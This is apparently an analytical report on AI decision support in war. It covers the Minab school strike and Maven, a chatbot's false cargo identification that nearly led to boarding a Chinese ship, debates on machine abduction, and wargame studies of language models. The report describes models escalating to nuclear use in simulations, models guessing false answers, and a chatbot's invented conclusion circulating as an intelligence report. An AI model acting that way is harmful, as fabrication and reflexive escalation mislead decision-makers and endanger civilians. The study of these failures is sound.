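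The account of Maven's part in the strike comes mainly from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and that Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced their role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

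Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is compatible with what Bloomberg's sources said. If the database listed a site as military, software that recommended it was working as designed. People could still have trusted the recommendation too much, by assuming that the site's presence on the list meant somebody had recently checked it.

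A force can make this mistake without AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff misplaced a Yugoslav military agency on the map, and the databases used to check the target lacked the embassy's current location. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Lewis said that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

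The staff who approved the strike made an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation. The main open question about the software's role is whether they would have caught the mistake without Maven. If the older process relied on the same database and the same overworked reviewers, the school might have been hit anyway. If that process took hours partly because analysts looked at recent images of each site, Maven may have removed the step at which someone would have noticed the playground. The published accounts don't settle which is closer to the truth.

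Explanations of the Minab strike often cite the pace of the attack. Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time for meaningful verification of targets. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long staff spent checking each target, because the opening attack was planned and they could have checked a fixed site like this one weeks earlier. A more useful figure would be how long a person spent reviewing the Minab site before the attack began, but nobody has published it.

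Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment. Even if he is right, it is unclear what the person saw before approving the strike and whether a language model was involved. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly running within Maven at the time, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

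Published death tolls range from 156, in O'Connor, to more than 170, in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). UN News (2026) reported a figure that the UN mission's chair gave in March, and the mission later published a lower one.

| Deaths | Children among them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 168 | "The vast majority" schoolgirls | UN mission's chair, March (UN News) |
| Over 170 | Mostly students | Klare, May |
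| At least 168 | Not given | A separate UN communication, July (EconoTimes) |
| 157 | 123 | UN mission's later finding (EconoTimes) |
| 156 | 120 | O'Connor, November |

The lower figures are probably more reliable. They are more recent, they come with a count of the children, and the mission had time to investigate before giving its own figure. The July communication passed on information the UN had received and did not present 168 as a final count. The mission also said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

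The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November. It opened a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In July a group of Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. By October the report had been nearly finished for months, and advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

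The outdated record is the best-supported part of the story, because several news organisations reported it and satellite images show the changes at the site. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is less well supported. It rests on unnamed people describing an unpublished inquiry, and some of them may have had reasons to blame the software or the staff who used it. The inquiry's report, if the Pentagon publishes it, could show how staff reviewed the site and which records they opened.

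### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

A few weeks or months into the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

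*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) cites two of CNN's sources as saying that military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship. Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts to work out what was on board. According to Schuler, the analyst then had AI write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the document circulated within the military.

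Keating thinks the episode looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That fairly describes the analyst, who appears to have made an error of commission by passing on a wrong answer. It fits the report's readers less well, because they may not have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo and may have thought they were relying on a colleague. When a machine's conclusion appears in an ordinary report, officers can give it the extra trust that the personnel in *Black Box Warfare* gave to human sources, even if they would have questioned it on a chatbot's screen.

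Intelligence officers made similar mistakes before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to question where their data came from or to brief colleagues on the uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

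The published accounts don't identify the chatbot or give the analyst's questions, and they don't establish whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread a manifest or drew a bad inference from ambiguous intercepts. It may have expressed doubts that were left out when the analyst had the report written up. It is also unclear why officials looked at the intelligence again. They could have been following a routine check before any boarding, or one sceptical person could have asked for the source. A routine check would be more reassuring, because if the discovery depended on one person's question, the next false report might get through.

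CNN could not determine the ship's cargo and did not specify its destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Central Command had not responded when that article appeared, and the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment. The claim that the episode nearly started a war is one source's opinion. China would certainly have protested a boarding, but any further response is a guess.

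Four sources make it likely that the report was false and that forces were preparing to act on it. But the evidence is thin, because the public version of events depends on a single news organisation, whose account the other articles repeat.

### What failures can show about causes

The public knows about these cases because something went badly wrong or very nearly did. When an analyst takes a farm truck off a target list, nobody outside the headquarters hears about it. A famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false, but even his story became widely known only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Keating suggests that people who call for a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind.

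Refusals of sound advice are missing too, because they leave no bombed building for reporters to investigate. Counting known disasters will therefore make over-reliance look more common than distrust, even if it isn't.

The cases also can't establish how often human review fails. The US and Israel had struck about 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor. Suppose, for illustration, that staff received 1,000 wrong recommendations in that time. If reviewers caught 990 of them, 10 wrong strikes would have followed; if they caught 500, 500 would have followed. Reporters might have confirmed the strike on one school in either case, because a strike on a school full of children attracts far more attention than one on an empty warehouse.

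Hindsight is also a problem. On the *Vincennes*, in the Minab databases and in the file on the Chinese ship, someone in the force already had the information that would have exposed the mistake. Investigators find such things partly because they search backwards from a disaster. Nobody has gone through the files of successful strikes to count the notes that reviewers ignored without harm. An unread warning in the Minab file explains little if one file in five contains one, but it matters a great deal if only one in a thousand does.

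Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Aegis and Patriot to compare the Navy, which favoured human decisions, with the Army, which favoured the machine's. Both had fatal accidents, so neither approach guarantees safety. But three shootdowns can't show which approach is safer. The Navy and Army accidents happened 15 years apart and involved different threats, and the number of correct decisions made under each approach is unknown.

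A single case can still show that something is possible. A person approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, so human approval does not ensure an effective check. The Minab case shows how one outdated record can pass through a whole chain of reviewers. The Chinese ship case shows that going back to the original intelligence can stop an operation even when aircraft are already in the air.

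To find out whether AI has made such errors more or less common, a force would need a record of every recommendation the AI made, including those officers rejected, and of what was actually at each site. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis said that a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations.

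## What machine advisers miss: common sense, context and situations without precedent

The database behind the strike on the school in Minab was years out of date, and better analysis of it would not have revealed a playground. Some critics of military AI argue more broadly that a machine can reason well in the abstract and still give bad advice, because it lacks the everyday knowledge of people and things that an officer uses without noticing.

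Suppose a decision-support system monitors an army across a border. One evening, 300 military vehicles leave their barracks, queue for fuel and drive towards the frontier. In the system's training data, movements like these came before invasions, so it reports a probable attack. But the trucks are taking soldiers home to their families for a national holiday the next day, as people living in the garrison town would know.

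Some invented numbers show how much the missing fact matters. Say that in a tense week the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 percent. Vehicles would move like this on 90 percent of nights when an attack was coming, and on 1 percent of nights when it wasn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

Chance of an attack = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 48%

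On the night before a holiday, the vehicles might move like this half the time even when no attack is planned. Replacing the final 0.01 with 0.5 cuts the chance of an attack to about 2 percent. A sharper satellite image would not change this estimate, because nobody doubted that the vehicles had moved.

Knowing the date isn't enough either. In 1968 North Vietnam and the Viet Cong launched the Tet offensive during the lunar new year, when many South Vietnamese soldiers were home on leave. If a holiday triples the chance of an attack, to 3 percent, the answer rises from 2 to 5 percent. To weigh the two effects, an analyst has to know something about why soldiers go home and why generals try to surprise the enemy.

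An engineer could add a calendar to the system, but nobody can list in advance every fact that could have explained the trucks, such as a football final, a general's funeral or a flooded road. A model trained only on vehicle tracks has no input for any of these. A language model is trained on text that covers holidays, funerals and floods, so it could probably suggest the right explanation if someone gave it the date and place. It would still have no access to a leave order that the other army's commander signed that morning.

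### The argument from logic

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, reject the usual reply that more data and better models will fix such failures. Their argument depends on the difference between induction and abduction. Induction means using past cases to predict new ones. If similar movements came before four of the last five offensives, an analyst might conclude that an offensive is likely. Abduction means looking for an explanation that would make a surprising observation unsurprising. If the trucks are full of soldiers and tomorrow is a holiday, the analyst might guess that the soldiers are going home. The American scientist Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the idea of abduction in the 19th century, according to TechTalks' *Abductive inference*. An abductive guess can be right even if nothing similar has happened before.

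In outline, the argument runs:

1. Decisions in war require abductive reasoning.
2. Machine learning is inductive.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can stand in for the other.
4. More data or computing power will therefore not overcome AI's limits in command.

Hunter and Bowen apply the conclusion to tactics as well as strategy, and to AI that assists a commander as well as AI that replaces one.

The claim about war rests on the argument that each command decision depends on circumstances that won't recur. Wilcox and Metcalf adopt this argument and cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards and found no meaningful pattern in them. But if there is no pattern, human commanders can't have learned one either.

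Gerras and Hill (2025), who teach at the US Army War College, cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that expert intuition is trustworthy only when the expert has had repeated practice and prompt feedback in a predictable environment. Wars seldom provide these conditions, and a commander who guesses badly may not live to learn from it. Gerras and Hill also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that crude statistical formulas predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians did. But Meehl's formulas drew on records of earlier patients, and a force entering a new kind of war has few comparable records to give a machine. Gerras and Hill therefore remove the presumption that humans will judge better than machines in such a war, but they do not establish that machines will judge better.

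Machine learning can fairly be called inductive in its training, which adjusts a model until it fits a large set of examples. But this doesn't show that everything the trained model produces is a projection of past cases, since people also learn from examples and go on to have new ideas. According to *The Incalculability of the Generated Text*, the theorist Luciana Parisi holds that machine learning already relies on abduction. But Parisi seems to mean that algorithms search and recombine huge volumes of data, which Hunter and Bowen could accept without changing their position.

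Hunter and Bowen identify undecidability as the biggest hurdle for AI in command. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly answer every instance of it. They cite a 2019 proof that players can set up the card game Magic: The Gathering to run any computer program, so no procedure can always work out who will win. War is surely no easier to calculate. But this limit applies to generals too, and it rules out only a machine that is always right. Chess programs, for example, have beaten the best human players for decades, although nobody has solved the game.

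The paper's date also matters. The journal received it on 3 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its notes, the paper dismisses general AI as existing only in science fiction.

### Prediction, and judgment about aims

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a truck is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. For example, someone must decide how much risk to bystanders is acceptable in order to destroy the launcher, and no amount of drone footage can settle that.

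Machine learning has made prediction cheap. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheap prediction to raise the demand for human judgment in the same way. They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how easily someone can define the aim:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Aim is easy to define | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
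| Aim is hard to define | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The Minab strike fits the upper right cell. The aim of hitting Revolutionary Guard sites was clear enough, but the data on this site were wrong.

The table also shows where Goldfarb and Lindsay disagree with Hunter and Bowen, since it gives machines a useful role in intelligence and planning. More data would enlarge that role, but *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) argues that good data and clear judgment may both be scarce in war.

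Who exercises judgment depends on whether anyone can specify it in advance. If a commander can write down exactly when to act, one decision governs thousands of cases and senior commanders gain power. But each new prediction needs a fresh judgment, often from a junior officer, when the right action depends on local details. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most cases in war to be of this second kind. Junior officers would then need political sense and enough technical skill to tell when the machine's data no longer fit the situation.

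One objection is that a language model, given a general's past orders, could draft a plausible statement of how much risk the general would accept. Goldfarb and Lindsay would presumably call this a prediction about somebody's judgment, which makes their claim partly true by definition. The claim still matters in practice, because there is no settled judgment for the model to predict if the general has not made up their mind, or if two allied governments disagree about what the war is for.

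### A crisis exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

Wilcox and Metcalf cite an exercise held on 1 July 2025 as evidence that machines can't reason abductively. US Army officers on a basic course for strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. They used Donovan for advice, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o in the War College's other wargame that month. Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students eventually proposed.

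At the end, the lead facilitator said that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan since it stopped being a popular news topic. The island did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not suggest something its inputs gave no cue for, and that no amount of prompting would have changed this.

This is weak evidence of a failure of abduction. The United States and China have had crises involving Taiwan before, and GPT-4o's training text must have contained thousands of pages on the subject, but the model didn't bring that material up. A simpler explanation is that it answered the question it was given. Asking it what the proposals left out would have been an easy test, but nobody appears to have done so.

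The students also missed Taiwan, though they have none of the supposed limits of machine learning. The facilitator noticed the gap by comparing this class with earlier ones, which is closer to induction than to abduction. The exercise instead illustrates a blind spot that the students and the model shared. A model that works from a staff's own papers may confirm the staff's view of what the problem is, and so be least useful when that view is too narrow. One class with an old model can't show how often this happens.

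### Problems nobody had solved before

Models have since solved problems whose answers were not in their training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (The Decoder, May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, July 2026). In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption underlying much of computer science, with a proof that a computer had checked line by line (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026).

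ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Hunter and Bowen mean by abduction. This test puts players in a small, unfamiliar game without instructions, and they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

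Finding a hidden rule that explains why a game behaves strangely is abduction in the ordinary sense of the word. Anyone who still holds that machine learning can't do abduction would need a narrower definition that excludes these games, and a reason to think that command requires abduction of that narrower kind. The claim that more data and computing power could never close the gap looks wrong, at least as a claim about reasoning.

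Some evidence points the other way. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. The models were reproducing history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson don't name the models or say how many games they ran. They propose starting from an exact historical situation and changing it step by step to find where a model stops following the historical record.

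Mathematics and puzzle games also leave out much of what makes war hard. A mathematical problem states everything the solver needs, and a computer can check the proof. In a puzzle game, the player sees the effect of each move at once and faces no deception. The results therefore show that models can handle an unfamiliar problem when the evidence is in front of them, which was the point in dispute with Hunter and Bowen, but they reveal little about problems where the decisive fact is missing from that evidence.

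A highly original plan may look wrong to a commander and still be right. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) gives the example of Ulysses Grant, who marched his army away from its supply lines in 1863 and took Vicksburg after William Sherman had predicted disaster. But a plan can also look wrong because the machine lacks a fact that everyone on the staff knows, and the staff can't tell which is the case from the plan's strangeness alone.

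### What better reasoning does not supply

Wilcox and Metcalf report that language models in the War College's 2025 experiments were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about geography and at remembering material beyond a certain length. Newer models may have reduced these faults of ability. Four other weaknesses depend less on how capable the model is.

No model can deduce a leave order from truck movements if the order is absent from its data. Unlike a system that only draws boxes on a map, a model that reasons well may be able to identify the missing fact and prompt staff to check whether the next day is a holiday. This would help if someone has time to find out.

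The better a model reasons from a record that is no longer true, the more convincing its false conclusion may be. The model could catch some errors, such as the one at Minab, by comparing records with recent images, but only if the force connects it to those images and has it make the comparison. Training data also go out of date. A model trained in the spring has no information about a coup that summer unless somebody supplies it.

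The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead of declining to answer when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59 percent. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. If a staff asked 100 factual questions that were beyond the model, it would get about 59 false answers from GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 from Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed the most of these four models even though it solved every ARC-AGI-3 game on its adapted set-up, so skill at reasoning does not guarantee that a model will decline questions it can't answer.

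A machine adviser can miss aims that an order leaves unstated. An order to cut a road may not mention that the army will need the road's bridge next week, because everyone on the staff already knows. A plan that destroys the bridge would still follow the order. Better reasoning helps a model guess at unstated aims, but the model can confirm its guess only by asking. Crisis simulations also show that small changes in what the instructions say about aims can have large effects.

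### Language models in simulated crises

In early experiments, language models in charge of fictional countries tended to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run a nation for 14 turns, each representing a day. They tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, and a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyber-attack or no conflict. Each turn, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences.

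The researchers sorted the actions by severity and combined them into an escalation score. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No people played the same game, so the study can't show whether humans would have been more restrained. The instructions also described some nations as wanting to overturn the world order, which gave the models a reason to be aggressive.

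*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a wargame. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academia, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a crisis near Taiwan between an American carrier group and a swarm of Chinese militia boats. After the first round, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game by simulating a whole team's discussion. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each configuration.

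Across both rounds, the teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates statistically indistinguishable from the human teams'. GPT-4 matched people on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled people less. With only 48 human teams, there may be moderate differences even on the actions counted as matches.

The models were more warlike than people only in some respects. In the first round, all three were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Payne, whose own simulations are described below, summarises the study as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues write only that model responses can be more aggressive.

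The models were poor at imitating differences between people. Whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions showed what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". A staff that used such a model to rehearse arguments or imagine a particular opponent would have received much the same responses each time.

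Lamparth and colleagues also tested the models with and without the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire unless fired upon. One possible reason is that a strict ranking puts any reduction in danger to the crew above any risk of war. A human adviser would probably assume that the president didn't mean that. The researchers did not report testing human teams without the priorities, so people might have reacted the same way.

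Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

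Counting both sides when a model played itself, each model appeared 14 times:

| Share of appearances in which the model reached this level or a higher one | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or displays | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

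The three cases in the bottom row are one in which Gemini chose all-out war and two in which accidents pushed GPT-5.2 up to that level from choices that were already extreme. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions in any of the 21 games.

League and Dawson cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations. In Payne's main results, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The table implies that 32 of the 42 sides reached the level of tactical use. At least one side therefore reached it in at least 16 of the 21 games, and the share could also be 95 percent.

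GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. This may be a sensible response to the rules, since a player who is losing near the deadline has little to lose by gambling. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which could account for part of the change.

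League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first each side set its own goals and described its moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

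They suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between the explanations. If a version led to nuclear use half the time, there would still be a one in eight chance of three runs all ending without it. They also changed both the stated goals and the menu of moves from Payne's design, and don't know which change mattered. A few hundred runs of one scenario with a single fixed model, varying the goals and the menu separately, could settle the question.

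Payne's results suggest that both explanations are partly right. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario changed, which supports League and Dawson. But in games without deadlines, played under the same rules, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained while Claude typically escalated to strategic nuclear threats.

### Playing a leader and advising one

All these simulations measured what a model did when it made the decisions or imitated the people making them. Rivera and colleagues think models are more likely to advise human leaders, but warn that leaders who rely heavily on a model could in effect leave the decision to it. Their experiment included no human leaders.

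A hawkish model's effect as an adviser depends on how often leaders follow it. Suppose that leaders working alone would use force in 10 of 100 crises, and that a model recommends force in 60 of them, independently of what the leaders would have done. If leaders defer to the model in one disagreement out of ten, they will use force in 15 crises. If they defer in nine out of ten, they will use it in 55. The simulations can at best estimate how often a model would recommend force, and they do not measure how often leaders would defer to it.

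Even the 60 may not carry over to an advisory role. A model playing a head of state has been told to portray a character in a dramatic situation, and Payne's scenarios made one of the two leaders inclined to take risks. The model's moves may reflect how such characters behave in histories and thrillers. The same model might give cautious advice if an official asked it to set out the risks of a strike. A game with a menu also requires a choice every turn, whereas an adviser can recommend waiting or explain what information would change the recommendation.

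Some of the behaviour a model shows when it plays a leader could carry over when it advises one. For example, a model that never makes concessions as a leader might also leave them out of the options it drafts. When Donovan served as an adviser on 1 July 2025, its first recommendation was more aggressive than the students' final policy. But this compares a first draft with a finished one, and nobody recorded what the students would have first proposed without Donovan.

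A direct test would be to give teams of officials the same crisis, let half the teams consult a model, and compare their decisions. Lamparth and colleagues assembled 48 teams of suitable people, but the teams and the models played separately.

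## How facing an AI-assisted force changes an opponent's calculation of risk

When a force takes advice from machines, its opponents have to allow for that. A state considering an attack must guess how quickly and how well the defender will react, and whether the reaction could start a much larger war. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain, so deterrence depends on these guesses even when they are wrong.

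### A challenger's arithmetic

Suppose a state, the challenger, is deciding whether to seize an island from a neighbour. In a simple model:

Value of attacking = (1 − r)G − rL − eD

Here r is the chance that the defender resists effectively. The challenger gains G if the defender fails to do so, and loses L if it succeeds. There is also a chance e that the fighting escalates out of control, at a cost of D. All of these are the challenger's own estimates. With invented values of 10 for G, 8 for L and 100 for D, and with waiting counted as worth nothing:

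| Defender | r | e | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.4 | 0.01 | 6 − 3.2 − 1 = +1.8 |
| Faster with AI | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 − 4 − 1 = 0 |
| More accident-prone with AI | 0.4 | 0.03 | 6 − 3.2 − 3 = −0.2 |

The faster defender has made attacking no longer worthwhile by making failure more likely. The accident-prone defender fights no better than before, but a conflict with it is more likely to escalate. In this example, one extra percentage point of escalation risk deters as much as five and a half extra points of effective resistance, so increasing the risk of escalation can look like an easy way to deter.

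But the bottom row assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose the defender's warning software might mistake an exercise for an attack, so that the same 3 percent danger exists even if the challenger does nothing. Waiting is then worth −3, and attacking, at −0.2, becomes the better choice. If w is the chance of uncontrolled escalation when the challenger waits, the comparison is:

Advantage of attacking over waiting = (1 − r)G − rL − (e − w)D

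Any danger that is present either way cancels out. Danger deters only if restraint removes it.

The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when they raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise, Able Archer. NATO was not attacking anyone, but its restraint did not remove the danger.

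Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes the same condition from the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. A deterrent threat must come with reassurance that an opponent who complies will not be punished. Lonergan expects autonomy and speed to make threats more credible but reassurance weaker, because an opponent may doubt that anyone could stop the machine in time. Better information could help deterrence if the algorithms are reliable. In the model, software that can distinguish an exercise from an invasion lowers w.

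### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling wanted to explain how a state could use the threat of nuclear war against an opponent able to retaliate. The opponent has good reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can create a risk of war that nobody fully controls, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". In one of his examples, two mountaineers share a rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but one can edge towards the drop until the other gives in.

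In the same way, a believable 3 percent chance of a war with a loss of 100 is enough for the defender of the island, provided that waiting is safe. It doesn't have to convince anyone that it would choose such a war. The defender runs the same risk, so the method makes sense only if it values keeping the island more than avoiding a 3 percent chance of catastrophe.

A related method is for a leader to give up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, which leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, considers an automated launch system as a way of throwing out the wheel. An opponent gains less by testing a leader's nerve as the response becomes more automatic.

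In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it and can still swerve. If both drivers do it, they crash. In Payne's simulated crises between language models, two copies of Claude assessed each other's threats as highly credible, yet the crisis still escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn.

Johnson also describes two habits of mind that could make such threats fail. Leaders tend to overestimate their own control over events, and to see adversaries as more centralised and coordinated than they are. A challenger with the first habit might put e at 1 percent when it is 3 percent, and so attack a defender whose dangerous systems should have deterred it. A challenger with the second might mistake a machine's accident for something the defender ordered, and retaliate. Johnson acknowledges that these arguments are mostly deductive, because there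 is little evidence on how nuclear crises escalate.

A commander who only takes advice from a decision-support system is formally free to back down. But if the commander nearly always follows the system's recommendations, an opponent has reason to treat them as a single decision-maker.

### Guessing how far the commander defers

Suppose that after an attack there is a chance q that the defender's machine recommends a dangerous escalation, and a chance h that its commander would order one without any advice. If the commander simply follows the machine in a share f of cases, the risk the challenger faces is:

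e = fq + (1 − f)h

The table uses 5 percent for q, 1 percent for h and 0.4 for r. The third column assumes that waiting is safe. The last column assumes that the machine can't distinguish an exercise from an attack, so it is equally likely to recommend escalation whether or not the challenger waits. It also assumes that the commander would never escalate unprovoked without the machine's advice.

| How often the commander defers (f) | Escalation risk after an attack (e) | Advantage of attacking if waiting is safe | Advantage of attacking if the machine can't tell the difference |
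|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| 50% | 3.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| 90% | 4.6% | −1.8 | +2.7 |

If an opponent can wait safely, the commander's deference to the machine makes attacking riskier, and attacking is no longer worthwhile once the commander defers in more than 45 percent of cases. If the machine cannot tell whether the opponent is attacking, deference makes attacking more attractive, because it adds more to the danger of waiting than to the danger of attacking. Over-reliance can therefore strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how often the machine gives false alarms.

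The challenger has little evidence for estimating f, which even the defender may never have measured. Public commitments specify only who makes the final decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a US law that calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A president who approved every machine recommendation would still formally comply with both.

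An opponent will probably draw conclusions from other evidence, such as the US Army's hope of making a thousand targeting decisions an hour. A government that advertises such speed to look formidable also implies that its officers have little time to check each decision. Some opponents will conclude that its forces are hard to beat, while others will conclude that they are easy to provoke by accident.

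### RAND's wargame with crewed and uncrewed forces

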